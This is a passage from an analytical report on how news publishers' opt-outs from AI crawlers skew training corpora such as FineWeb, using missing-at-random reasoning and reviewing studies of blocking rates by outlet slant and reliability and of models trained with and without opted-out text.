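The first effect follows from the definition of conditional probability. Among articles with known traits x, the share of collected articles that say y is

p(y | x, R = 1) = p(y, R = 1 | x) / P(R = 1 | x)

The numerator is the probability that an article says y and is also in the corpus. It equals the probability that the article says y, multiplied by the probability that an article saying y is in the corpus. Substituting this gives

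p(y | x, R = 1) = p(y | x) × P(R = 1 | x, y) / P(R = 1 | x)

The term p(y | x) describes all the articles, and the fraction after it measures the distortion. The fraction is the share of one kind of article that the corpus contains, divided by the share of all articles that it contains. Suppose that, in a set of outlets with the same known traits, half of the articles lead with the tax cut's cost. If the corpus contains 40% of those articles and 80% of the rest, it contains 60% overall. The fraction for articles that lead with the cost is then 40/60, or 2/3, so they make up 50% × 2/3, or 33%, of these outlets' articles in the corpus.

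If an article's content doesn't affect its chance of being in the corpus once x is known, the fraction is 1. The articles are then missing at random, and those that remain are representative of the missing ones with the same x. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) presents a theorem that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for recovering p(y | x) from the selected data alone.

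The second effect appears when a reader, or a model, puts all the outlets together:

p(y | R = 1) = Σ p(y | x, R = 1) × p(x | R = 1)

The last term is the mix of outlets in the corpus, which can change even if every article is missing at random. In the worked example, suppose 70% of group 1's articles and 30% of group 2's lead with the cost, and the same percentages hold among the withheld articles. Opt-outs then lower the share of articles in the corpus that lead with the cost from 54% to 45.9%, so most now lead with growth, although no outlet has changed its reporting.

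A language model predicts each token from the text before it. If that text identifies the outlet, the model can draw on what it has learned about that outlet. But someone who asks a chatbot what a tax cut would do seldom names a newspaper, so the model has to combine what different outlets would say.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents, generated from three equally common types of author. One type believed one set of claims, another believed a rival set, and the third believed both. The documents carried no author labels. Of the documents produced by a small model trained on them, 31% fitted the first set of beliefs, 33% fitted the rival set, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. The mix of authors in the output was approximately the same as in the training text.

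The model had also learned to tell the authors apart. From its internal state at the fifth token of a document, Andreas could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. A prompt that hints at a source can therefore pull the answer towards that source. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give an equation for this, which for news outlets becomes

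p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | outlet, prompt) × p(outlet | prompt)

The last term depends on each outlet's share of the corpus and on the clues in the prompt. If a prompt uses wording that is equally common in both groups, the weight on group 1 equals its share of articles, which falls from 60% to 39.6% after the opt-outs. If the wording is twenty times as common in group 1 as in group 2, the weight falls only from 97% to 93%. A change in the mix of outlets should therefore matter most for short, neutrally worded questions.

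The equation assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, which real models have not done. They may also favour some kinds of source over others. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on conflicting claims came to favour the version in formal sources, such as newspapers and scientific reports. The paper proposes that this happens because text from these sources agrees more often with the rest of the training data. If that is correct, losing newspapers could affect answers more than their share of the corpus suggests.

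Ordinary pretraining also gives the model no explicit label for where a document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. Users could then steer the model by adding a domain to the prompt. The model scored 7.3 points higher on a test of common-sense questions when the prompt included the address of a trivia site than when it included that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. In principle, a label like this would let a user ask for group 1's coverage directly, instead of getting a blend that depends on who opted out.

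Labels may have a drawback, though. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden characteristics from a short prompt. The mix of outlets matters most for short prompts.

### When does an opt-out depend on what an outlet says?

An opt-out that a platform sets for all its customers is the closest equivalent to a computer fault that deletes a random tenth of a poll's interviews. Lawenda found one on Shoptet, an e-commerce platform used mainly in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, apparently through a single software update that applied the same default regardless of what a shop had written.

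If a hosting company withheld the pages of a random cross-section of newspapers by default, their articles would be missing completely at random. But platforms attract particular kinds of customer, so Shoptet's default removes Czech and Slovak shopping pages and hardly any news. For a developer who knows which platform each site uses, those pages are missing at random. This may not hold if owners who change the default write different things from owners who keep it.

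Text withheld because of an outlet's size is also missing at random if the developer knows the size. Large publishers have lawyers and archives worth licensing, so they have more reason to refuse crawlers. If refusal is unrelated to reporting among outlets of the same size, the large outlets that remain can represent the large ones that left. Other commercial motives work the same way if the developer can observe them. Reuters, for example, admits crawlers that offer a "fair value exchange", such as licence fees or traffic, according to Search Engine Journal's *More news sites default to blocking AI crawlers*.

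Size probably doesn't fully explain the gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* examined popularity, a rough stand-in for size, and concluded that it did not account for the gap alone. Of the 14 most popular misinformation sites the researchers could reach, 10 had no rule blocking an AI crawler from the whole site. The study did not test organisation size itself, business model or the need to protect valuable content.

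Suppose ten regional newspapers publish equally often and match in size, rating and language. Five opt out, and 60% of their articles on a tax cut lead with its cost, compared with 30% in the five that stay. The figure for all ten is 45%, but a corpus built from the remaining papers shows 30%. The developer can't detect this difference from what it knows about the papers, so the missingness is non-ignorable.

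The five papers may have opted out for reasons other than their politics. A newspaper that runs expensive investigations into public spending has more to protect from AI companies, and those investigations may also make it more likely to lead with the cost.

Some outlets consider their own slant when deciding whether to block AI crawlers. Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media* reported that the conservative *Daily Wire* kept its site open partly so that AI would not have "all of the same biases as the establishment press". Two other conservative outlets, the *Daily Caller* and the *Washington Examiner*, blocked the crawlers. A developer who knew only that all three lean right would use the *Daily Wire* to represent the other two, even though it stayed open partly to influence what models say. Ownership is also an unreliable guide to which outlets block crawlers. Press Gazette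 found that Fox News did not block them even though Rupert Murdoch's other titles did.

As in a poll, a refusal can be a clue to what was withheld. In *I Prefer Not To Say*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) give the example of a health insurer, which could infer that customers who share no fitness data are less fit than average. An opt-out similarly suggests that a site is a reputable news outlet, since those are the sites that tend to block crawlers. But the developer would need to know how that outlet covers the tax cut compared with similar outlets that didn't opt out, and the opt-out doesn't indicate that.

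If a site blocks everything, adding the outlet's name to X makes every article missing at random by definition, because the outlet and the date completely determine whether an article is in the corpus. But this breaks another condition, overlap, which requires every kind of item in the target population to have some chance of being observed. For an outlet that has blocked everything, P(R = 1 | x) is zero, so the formula above divides by zero, and the corpus contains no articles from that outlet to learn from.

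*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a general tension. As researchers account for more traits, it becomes more plausible that they have left out nothing relevant, but less plausible that every combination of traits appears in the data. For news, X has to be detailed enough to separate outlets that report differently, but broad enough that each category contains outlets that allow crawling.

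Whether an opt-out can be ignored also depends on the subject. Two newspapers that cover taxes very differently may report the same football scores, so one paper's opt-out can be non-ignorable for taxes but harmless for football scores.

### Where the analogy strains

A poll starts from a sampling frame, a list that approximates the target population, such as a register of telephone numbers. The web has no complete list. Lawenda compared the domains in Common Crawl's recent crawls with the national registries of five countries and found that the crawls covered between 13.4% of registered domains in Germany and 31.0% in Poland. Common Crawl's crawler skips sites that block it, so some sites that opt out are missing from its list of domains as well as from its text. In Slovakia, the only one of the five countries whose registry publishes all its domains, the list missed about a third of the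 opt-outs.

Missing text is easier to estimate for news than for the web as a whole, because organisations that rate the media keep lists of thousands of outlets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* started from 4,079 sites rated by one of them, Media Bias/Fact Check. But that list focuses on English-language outlets and doesn't record how many articles each one publishes, so a developer would have to estimate the 60/40 split in the worked example before working out what is missing.

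Articles, unlike voters, can also be copied. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that in some collections used for pretraining, more than half of the documents have at least one duplicate. R is therefore a count, since an article may be in the corpus many times or not at all, whatever its publisher decided. Articles also don't survive at random, since a widely reprinted agency report is more likely to remain than a local paper's investigation that exists only on its own site.

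Developers also remove text on purpose. An article has to get past both the publisher's opt-out and the developer's filters, so its chance of being in the corpus is a product:

P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(collected | x, y) × P(kept | collected, x, y)

Filters work on the text itself, so the second factor usually depends directly on what an article says. C4's builders, for example, used lists of banned sites and offensive words. *AboutMe* (2024) matched web pages with their creators' self-descriptions to see whose writing each of ten common filters removed. Some developers exclude whole sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first dataset that leaves out Reddit and Common Crawl to limit discriminatory and offensive content. Developers also favour certain sources. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) notes that many models rely on the same few, including Wikipedia, books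 and popular online articles, none of which is a representative sample of language.

Filtering would leave non-ignorable gaps in a corpus, relative to all web text, even if no publisher had opted out. Filtering is easier to study than opt-outs, however, because the developer knows the rule and can inspect the discarded text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) urges developers to publish this information so that others can see what a corpus excludes as well as what it contains.

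Polling and model training differ most in their purpose. A pollster wants to estimate accurately what voters think, and counts each voter once because each has one vote. No similar rule determines how much an article should count. Developers want a useful model, and they may reasonably give a careful newspaper more weight than a site that invents stories, however many articles each publishes. Developers also change the model after pretraining, and *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models adapted to be assistants were consistently worse at predicting ordinary text than the models they came from. The equations above therefore describe a pretrained model better than a finished chatbot.

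What a model needs from its corpus depends on the task. It may need only enough surviving reports, from any outlets, to state the size of the tax cut correctly. Whether it leads with the cost or the growth depends much more on how much of the remaining text comes from each outlet.

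## Which outlets opt out, and has this changed training corpora?

According to the Reuters Institute, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, less than five months after OpenAI announced GPTBot. According to Best of AI's summary of an early 2024 Wired article, the company Originality AI found that more than 88% of top American news outlets blocked AI training crawlers, but none of the leading right-wing outlets did.

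Both counts covered only large outlets. Later studies compare thousands of outlets, and most of these studies sort them using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose reviewers judge each outlet's political slant and factual reliability.

### Who blocks the crawlers?

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 rated news outlets in September 2025. They then did the same for about 15,200 websites of all kinds, sorted by the politics of their audience. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. In *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, Zhu (2026) covered 9,611 news and media publishers.

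| Study | Date | What counts as blocking | Share of each group that blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, by slant | September 2025 | GPTBot | Neutral 58.0%, left-leaning 19.6%, right-leaning 4.1% |
| The same outlets, by factual rating | September 2025 | GPTBot | High 55.4%, mixed 8.4%, low 3.7% |
| Websites of all kinds, by audience | September 2025 | GPTBot | Balanced 18.5%, far left 7.3%, far right 7.0% |
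| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | At least one of 63 AI crawlers | Reputable 60.0%, misinformation 9.1% |
| Zhu | Presented July 2026 | At least one AI crawler | High-factual 47%, low-factual 8% |

In the news studies, reliable outlets block crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues calculated their percentages only from sites with a robots.txt file, which about a quarter of the misinformation sites lacked. Under the robots.txt convention, a crawler may treat a missing file as permission. When all working sites are counted, 57.8% of the reliable sites and 6.7% of the misinformation sites blocked at least one crawler, a slightly wider gap than in the published figures.

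The gap is also recent. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler. That share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. For corpora built from Common Crawl, the rule for its crawler, CCBot, matters most. The share of reputable sites blocking CCBot rose from 4.8% to 48.3% in that period, while the share of misinformation sites rose only from 1.0% to 3.1%.

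Robots.txt files exaggerate the difference between reputable and misinformation sites in what a crawler can collect. In these files, 42.2% of reputable sites and 3.0% of misinformation sites barred Anthropic's ClaudeBot, a fourteenfold difference. But when Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused, although they had answered an ordinary request. Together, the two methods would have kept ClaudeBot out of roughly 42% to 67% of reputable sites and 26% to 29% of misinformation sites, depending on how many sites used both. That gap is still large, but much smaller than fourteenfold. The result may be specific to ClaudeBot, because when the researchers used another Anthropic crawler's name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused.

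Zhu compared how each publisher treats the training and search crawlers of the same AI company. The share of outlets that blocked training exceeded the share that blocked search by 18 percentage points among high-factual outlets and by 4 points among low-factual ones. Search can send readers to the publisher and training doesn't, so blocking training looks more like a commercial decision than a general objection to AI. Convenience also matters, since the gap opened when OpenAI named GPTBot in August 2023 and gave publishers a specific training crawler to block. The gap narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a one-click tool that blocked many kinds of AI crawlers at once.

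### Why do two measures of slant disagree?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that news outlets MBFC rates as left-leaning block GPTBot almost five times as often as those it rates as right-leaning. They also found that sites with far-left audiences block it as often as sites with far-right audiences. The two results differ mainly because they cover different sets of websites.

The audience scores come from a 2018 study that matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records. A site scores −1 if only registered Democrats shared links to it, +1 if only Republicans did and 0 if both shared it equally. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a site hyperpartisan if it scores −0.5 or lower, or 0.5 or higher.

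Many of those sites are not news outlets. The researchers looked for pairs of words that appear in the same sentence more often on hyperpartisan sites than on balanced ones. On the left, the pairs included "student" with "Yale", "grants" with "NIH" (the American medical research agency) and "union" with "workers". On the right, they included "Jesus" with "God" and "faith" with "God". Universities, unions and churches have large partisan audiences in this sense, but they don't usually sell articles, so they have less reason to block crawlers. If such sites are common at both ends of the scale, they could hide a left–right difference among newspapers.

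The cut-offs also affect each group's blocking rate. A newspaper whose links are shared by 70 Democrats for every 30 Republicans would score about −0.4, so it would count as balanced by audience even if MBFC rated its content as left-leaning. If it blocked GPTBot, it would raise the blocking rate for balanced sites instead of the rate for left-leaning ones.

Two other studies support a left–right gap among news outlets. One, *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), examined 8,082 outlets rated by MBFC. Outlets rated "least biased" or "left-center" made up 52% of the sample but 75% to 92% of those blocking each AI platform. The study mostly counted blocks on search and retrieval crawlers, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

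*New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes the other study, which checked whether 153 American news and political outlets blocked each of 27 crawlers. Centre-left outlets named and blocked a crawler in about 32% of cases, roughly eight times the conservative rate. A political strategist founded both organisations, which use the findings to call for regulation. The sample is also small, but the larger academic studies found a difference in the same direction.

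The left–right gap therefore seems real for news, but it doesn't extend to the wider set of sites that people shared on Twitter. A developer should use the news figures to estimate how opt-outs affect news coverage, but they would exaggerate the skew in a whole web corpus, most of which isn't news.

### How reliable are the outlet ratings?

The studies are not fully independent, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and the PSG report all took their ratings from MBFC. If MBFC's reviewers rate established newspapers as more reliable than they are, all four will overstate how often reliable outlets block crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective.

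Their two groups also leave out much of the press. To count as reputable, a site needed high ratings for accuracy and credibility and one of the MBFC labels "pro-science", "least biased", "left-center" or "right-center". To count as misinformation, it needed low ratings for accuracy and credibility and a label as either a questionable source or a conspiracy and pseudoscience site. An accurate magazine that MBFC places firmly on the left or right is in neither group. The 60.0% and 9.1% figures therefore compare the two ends of the range and don't show how often accurate but partisan outlets opt out.

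Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's "neutral" group probably includes some outlets that lean slightly left or right. Across all their outlets, 34.2% blocked GPTBot. If every outlet belonged to one of the three slant groups, neutral outlets must have made up at least 38% of the sample to produce that average, and nearly half if the left and right groups were equal in size. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, MBFC rated only 29.2% of outlets "least biased". This comparison assumes that the two samples are not very different.

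A single rating also covers everything an outlet publishes, so a weather report on a far-right site counts as hyperpartisan and a misleading opinion column in a respected newspaper counts as highly factual. Ratings help identify which organisations block crawlers, but they are only a rough guide to the content of the missing articles.

### Why do some outlets opt out and others stay open?

One possible explanation is that right-leaning outlets admit crawlers to influence what models say, as the *Daily Wire* told Semafor it did. But the largest right-leaning outlets are divided. In the January 2026 count reported by Tobitt, the *Daily Mail*, *The Telegraph* and the *New York Post* blocked all 11 AI crawlers tested, while Fox News and GB News admitted them all. *The Independent* and Politico, which are not right-wing, also admitted all 11. Some right-wing outlets told Wired in 2024 that leaving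 their sites open had been a mistake, according to Best of AI, so at least some of the gap came from inattention.

The studies report blocking by slant and by factual rating separately, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures allow a rough test. GPTBot was blocked by 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings, 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ratings. If only factual rating affected blocking, more than nine in ten right-leaning outlets would need to have low ratings to explain their 4.1% blocking rate. But in Zhou and colleagues' sample, at most 57% of far-right outlets could be low-rated, because MBFC placed 17.7% of outlets on the far right and gave only 10.1% of all outlets a low rating. The samples differ, and the rates for mixed and low outlets are close enough that chance could matter, but slant or something that accompanies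 it probably reduces blocking beyond what factual ratings explain.

If only slant and factual rating determined whether an outlet opts out, the withheld articles would be missing at random, and the about 45% of high-rated outlets that still admit GPTBot could represent those that don't. Motives like the *Daily Wire*'s would make the missingness non-ignorable, meaning that adjusting for slant and rating would not fully correct for it.

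Across the web as a whole, popular sites opt out much more often. Among the million most visited websites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. In the five countries that Lawenda studied, sites on a popularity list opted out between 3.6 and 13.0 times as often as unlisted ones, and the difference remained after adjusting for country and web platform.

Popularity has a smaller effect on blocking among large news sites. The Reuters Institute found that 32% of outlets reaching at least a fifth of a country's online news audience blocked Google's AI crawler, compared with 22% of those reaching less than a tenth. The difference was even smaller for OpenAI's crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that popularity does not account for the gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites. Developers can look up a site's popularity, so they can adjust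 for any part of the gap it does explain.

Staff and money may explain more about which publishers opt out. A publisher needs someone to keep track of new crawlers, and it has little reason to block them unless its business suffers when a chatbot repeats its reporting. The Telegraph's search director said that publishers block AI crawlers because "there's almost no value exchange". At the end of 2023, the Reuters Institute found that 57% of print publications' websites blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters' websites and 31% of websites run by outlets that started online. Rates varied even more by country, from 79% of top sites in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland.

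Reputable outlets also seem to pay closer attention to AI crawlers than misinformation sites do. In June 2024, the AI search company Perplexity made headlines for ignoring robots.txt. The following month, 26 sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample went from giving its crawler partial access to blocking it completely. On misinformation sites, the crawler most often blocked in four of six snapshots was Huawei's PetalBot, which is not one of the best-known AI crawlers. That would make sense if these sites rarely update their lists of blocked crawlers.

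None of this measures resources directly. Zhao and Berman linked the websites of 30 newspaper publishers to job advertisements, but used the advertisements to study hiring, not to explain blocking. A developer can easily see whether an outlet is a newspaper or a broadcaster, but not how many reporters it employs. If larger newsrooms both block more and cover politics differently, adjusting for the type of outlet would leave some non-ignorable missingness.

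Licensing explains some of the exceptions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused others. Politico's site was open to AI crawlers, which Press Gazette links to Politico's parent company's deal with OpenAI. But *The Independent* and every site Press Gazette checked from the publisher Reach were also open, and Press Gazette mentions no deals for them.

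PSG's report counted about a dozen major deals covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum. For a developer without a licence, text from these publications is missing at random only if they cover events the same way as similar outlets without deals. But offers may go to the publishers with the most distinctive reporting.

Opt-outs set by default are the easiest to treat as ignorable, and in some countries they make up most opt-outs. In Lawenda's study, 3.82% of Czech sites opt out. Without Shoptet's default, the rate would be 0.84%. Where owners have to turn the setting on themselves, no more than 2.1% of a provider's sites use it.

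Reputable news sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, though, and such long lists suggest more deliberate choices. But the three most restrictive sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample, all regional American newspapers, each blocked exactly 54 crawlers, so they may well have copied the same template.

Lawenda found an undercount of opt-outs in Slovakia. The same problem will affect any study that finds its websites through Common Crawl, but not studies that start from MBFC's list of outlets.

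### How much text do these outlets take with them?

Longpre and colleagues counted tokens rather than outlets, which gives more weight to sites that supply more text. They studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora built from Common Crawl. On the roughly 4,000 websites that supplied the most text, robots.txt files fully restricted nearly 45% of news tokens by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. Of all tokens from those sites, 20% to 33% were fully restricted, depending on the corpus. Across the entire corpora, including millions of small sites, the fully restricted share of all tokens rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%.

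These figures overstate the loss to any one developer, because the researchers counted a token as restricted if its site shut out at least one of several AI companies or web archives. On C4's largest sites, the restrictions covered 25.9% of tokens for OpenAI, 13.3% for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. The three corpora also predate most of the opt-outs, so they still contain the restricted text. The audit shows what a developer would lose by applying the new rules to old text or crawling the same sites again.

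Longpre and colleagues forecast that opt-outs would cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of tokens by April 2025. That fits reasonably well with what the Apertus team found when they applied robots.txt files from January 2025, which removed about 8% of their English tokens. Longpre and colleagues also expected corpora that respect robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media, and towards the websites of shops and organisations.

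Zhou and colleagues found that the number of outlets that opt out is a poor predictor of the effect on slant. They weighted each outlet by its 2022 search traffic and tracked the outlets still open to each AI company. With this weighting, the results depend heavily on what a few of the largest outlets do. By December 2025, the pool open to ChatGPT's search and retrieval crawlers had become less factual and moved to the right. The pool open to Gemini barely changed on either measure, although 2,871 outlets had blocked it, more than had blocked any other platform. Most of those outlets used Google-Extended, the opt-out that covers training.

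### Did the make-up of FineWeb change?

FineWeb comes in batches that follow Common Crawl's releases, so researchers can check whether its sources changed as opt-outs spread. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared its first batch from 2020 with one from 2025, each containing more than 170 billion tokens. The share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

Opt-outs could produce a drop of that size. By May 2025, 48.3% of reputable news sites blocked CCBot. If those sites had supplied as much text as the others and nothing else had changed, the high-factual share would have fallen to about 0.24%.

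The figures for hyperpartisan text are harder to interpret, because the paper gives three sets that don't match.

| Where the figures appear | Reported change | What they are a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of news outlets | Far right from 19.3% to 24.8%, far left from 18.9% to 22.4%, 2020 to 2025 | Not stated |
| Analysis by audience | Both together from 27.7% to 31.0%, 2020 to 2025 | Described as tokens in FineWeb |
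| Discussion | Far left up by 54.6%, far right up by 43.5%, balanced down by 11.3%, before and after 2023 | Not stated; these are relative changes |

The shares in the news analysis are probably shares of the text from sites with a political rating, not of all the text in FineWeb. Otherwise, far-right sources alone would have supplied about 40 times as much text in 2020 as all the high-factual outlets together, which isn't plausible. The audience figures probably have a similar base, since only about 15,200 sites had a score. But the two analyses must group sites differently, because far-left and far-right text adds up to 38.2% in 2020 in one and 27.7% in the other.

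The audience figures are the easiest to check against the opt-out rates. If hyperpartisan sites supplied 27.7% of the text from scored sites in 2020, and opt-outs then removed 7% of their text and 18.5% of the text from balanced sites, the hyperpartisan share would rise to 30.4%. The reported share is 31.0%, so opt-outs at the observed rates could account for most of the increase.

The changes in the discussion are much larger. They imply that hyperpartisan text grew by 62% to 74% relative to balanced text, whereas the same opt-out rates would produce growth of only 14%. Most of that change must have another cause, unless the balanced sites that blocked CCBot had supplied much more text than those that didn't. All three sets show hyperpartisan text increasing relative to balanced text, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and the smallest estimate fits the opt-out rates best.

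Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that opt-outs caused any of these changes. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since in September 2022 balanced and hyperpartisan sites blocked CCBot at nearly the same rates, 2.6% and 3.0%. But Common Crawl fetches different pages each time, partisan sites may have published more, and newspapers may have put more articles behind paywalls. A stronger test would track individual outlets through successive batches to see whether the amount of their text falls after they block CCBot, compared with similar outlets that never did.

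The researchers also checked whether losing good sources had made FineWeb less educational. A decline was plausible because more than 20% of the tokens collected for FineWeb-Edu before 2024 came from websites that were blocking CCBot from those same pages by August 2025. The researchers sampled 10,000 passages from each batch since 2015 and scored them with the classifier Hugging Face used to build FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens that passed its threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. FineWeb can therefore lose reliable news while its educational score improves, because the classifier rates passages only on how useful they are for teaching.

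## Do models know less when news is withheld?

A model trained without a newspaper's articles may know as much as one trained with them. Other sites may report the same facts, and a single article may have little effect on a model. The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the withheld text, and ask both the same questions.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran this test for opt-outs. They call the difference between the two models' scores the data compliance gap:

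gap = score with the opted-out text − score without it

A positive gap means respecting opt-outs makes the model worse. The size of the gap depends on the subject of the questions, the model's size and design, and the amount of training text.

### What did removing the opted-out sites change?

Fan and colleagues retroactively applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb. This removed 8% of the tokens. The 20 sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and technology, or health. The mix of topics and formats hardly changed, except that the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, and the share of personal blogs rose.

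They then trained three models on 100 billion tokens each. The models were small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One model learned from the whole corpus and another from the corpus without the opted-out sites. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news sites, whether or not those sites had opted out, which cut about another 4% of the tokens.

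| Training text | Average of ten general tests | Average without WinoGrande | Questions from *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 42.5 | 41.4 | 28.9 |
| Opted-out sites removed | 42.8 | 41.1 | 27.5 |
| 1,158 news sites also removed | 42.6 | 41.4 | 27.3 |

The ten general tests cover school science, common sense and language. The model trained without the opted-out sites scored slightly higher overall than the model trained on everything, but only because of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It got 57.5% of those questions right, compared with 52.2% for the model trained on everything and 50% for guessing. Across the other nine tests it was 0.3 points behind. Differences this small are probably due to chance. All three models scored about 20% on a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, which is no better than guessing, so this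 test could not have shown a loss.

On Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type, the model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at facts from tables, lists and databases, and at spotting false statements written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured text, and that newspaper articles help models spot falsehoods, but they did not test these explanations separately. Removing all the news sites did not lower scores on political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, or on facts that had changed over time.

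### Did medicine or news suffer more?

Fan and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute. They took models trained without the opted-out sites and added some of the missing text back in the last stage of training.

In a training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding text from nine medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0 and the score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the biomedical score fell by 0.4 points and the claims score rose by 0.6, so most of the evidence for a medical gap comes from the longer run.

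Adding back ten news sites, including the BBC and *The Washington Post*, had no clear effect. Scores on a test built from Reuters articles fell by about half a point in both runs. But Reuters was not one of the ten sites, so the test could only detect knowledge of what other outlets had also reported. Scores on facts that change over time rose by just over a point in both runs, but in the shorter run the medical text raised them by as much.

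The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion, so these results don't show that medical text matters more than news. The researchers added each group in its natural proportion to a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens. If those figures describe the same corpus, the ten news sites made up about 0.02% of the training data in the last stage.

The most direct test of whether models lose news knowledge used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the whole corpus got 28.9% right, and the model trained without the opted-out sites got 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the difference is only 14 questions and could easily be due to chance. Another model, which was given the opted-out text only in the last tenth of its training, scored 26.9%, lower than the model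 that was never given it.

The test was also unlikely to detect a loss of knowledge. If the short runs sampled the 4.5-trillion-token corpus at random, each model was trained on only about 2% of it. The model with access to the *Times* would have been trained on roughly 20 of the articles behind the 1,000 questions. Since guessing scores 25%, learning every answer in those articles would have raised its score by only about 1.5 points.

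Much larger models do well on the same questions. Without access to the articles, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 89.8% right and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the questions, got 91.7%. They may have learned the answers from the *Times* or other outlets, or worked them out from the answer options. A matched pair of larger models could show how much of that knowledge depends on the *Times*.

### How much of the news was still there?

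Removing a newspaper's website doesn't remove copies of its articles from other sites. Fan and colleagues measured this by looking for documents that shared a run of 50 words with one of three sites that had opted out.

| Source of the matching text | Share of documents in the whole corpus | Share after removing opted-out sites | Second share as a percentage of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% | 75% |
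| Medical Xpress, a health news site | 0.702% | 0.637% | 91% |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 0.539% | 0.348% | 65% |

Many of the remaining *Times* matches were text that other sites had republished. For example, one blog had reprinted an article about a quantum computing laboratory, and the website Unilad had quoted at length from a billionaire's opinion piece. Medical Xpress had republished much of its matching text from other sources. It had carried an Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and the corpus still contained a copy from the website of *Hamodia*, a Jewish newspaper.

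A 50-word match may be only a quotation, so the table doesn't show how many complete articles survived. It also counts matching documents instead of original articles, so one report copied by 100 sites can count as 100 matches.

Copies matter because a model's knowledge of a fact depends mainly on whether the corpus contains text stating it. In experiments with Persian training text, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that removing the evidence for a fact made models less accurate about it, while removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. *Rewriting History* (2025) also found that models tended not to learn a fact when researchers removed the documents relevant to it, although some learned it anyway.

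A model may need only a few articles to learn about an event. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on computer-generated articles about events. Four to six articles per event, or about 4,000 to 6,000 words, gave the model preliminary knowledge of it. That training concentrated on 150 facts, so a model probably needs more coverage to learn about an event when training on trillions of tokens. A national election would still have ample coverage if every major newspaper opted out, but a planning dispute that only one local paper covered would not if that paper opted out.

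### Why did newspapers help in Norwegian?

The Norwegian government asked the country's National Library for evidence to inform a scheme to compensate authors whose work trains language models. The resulting Mímir project tested what copyrighted books and newspapers add to models with 7 billion parameters. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments, which found a much larger effect than the English ones.

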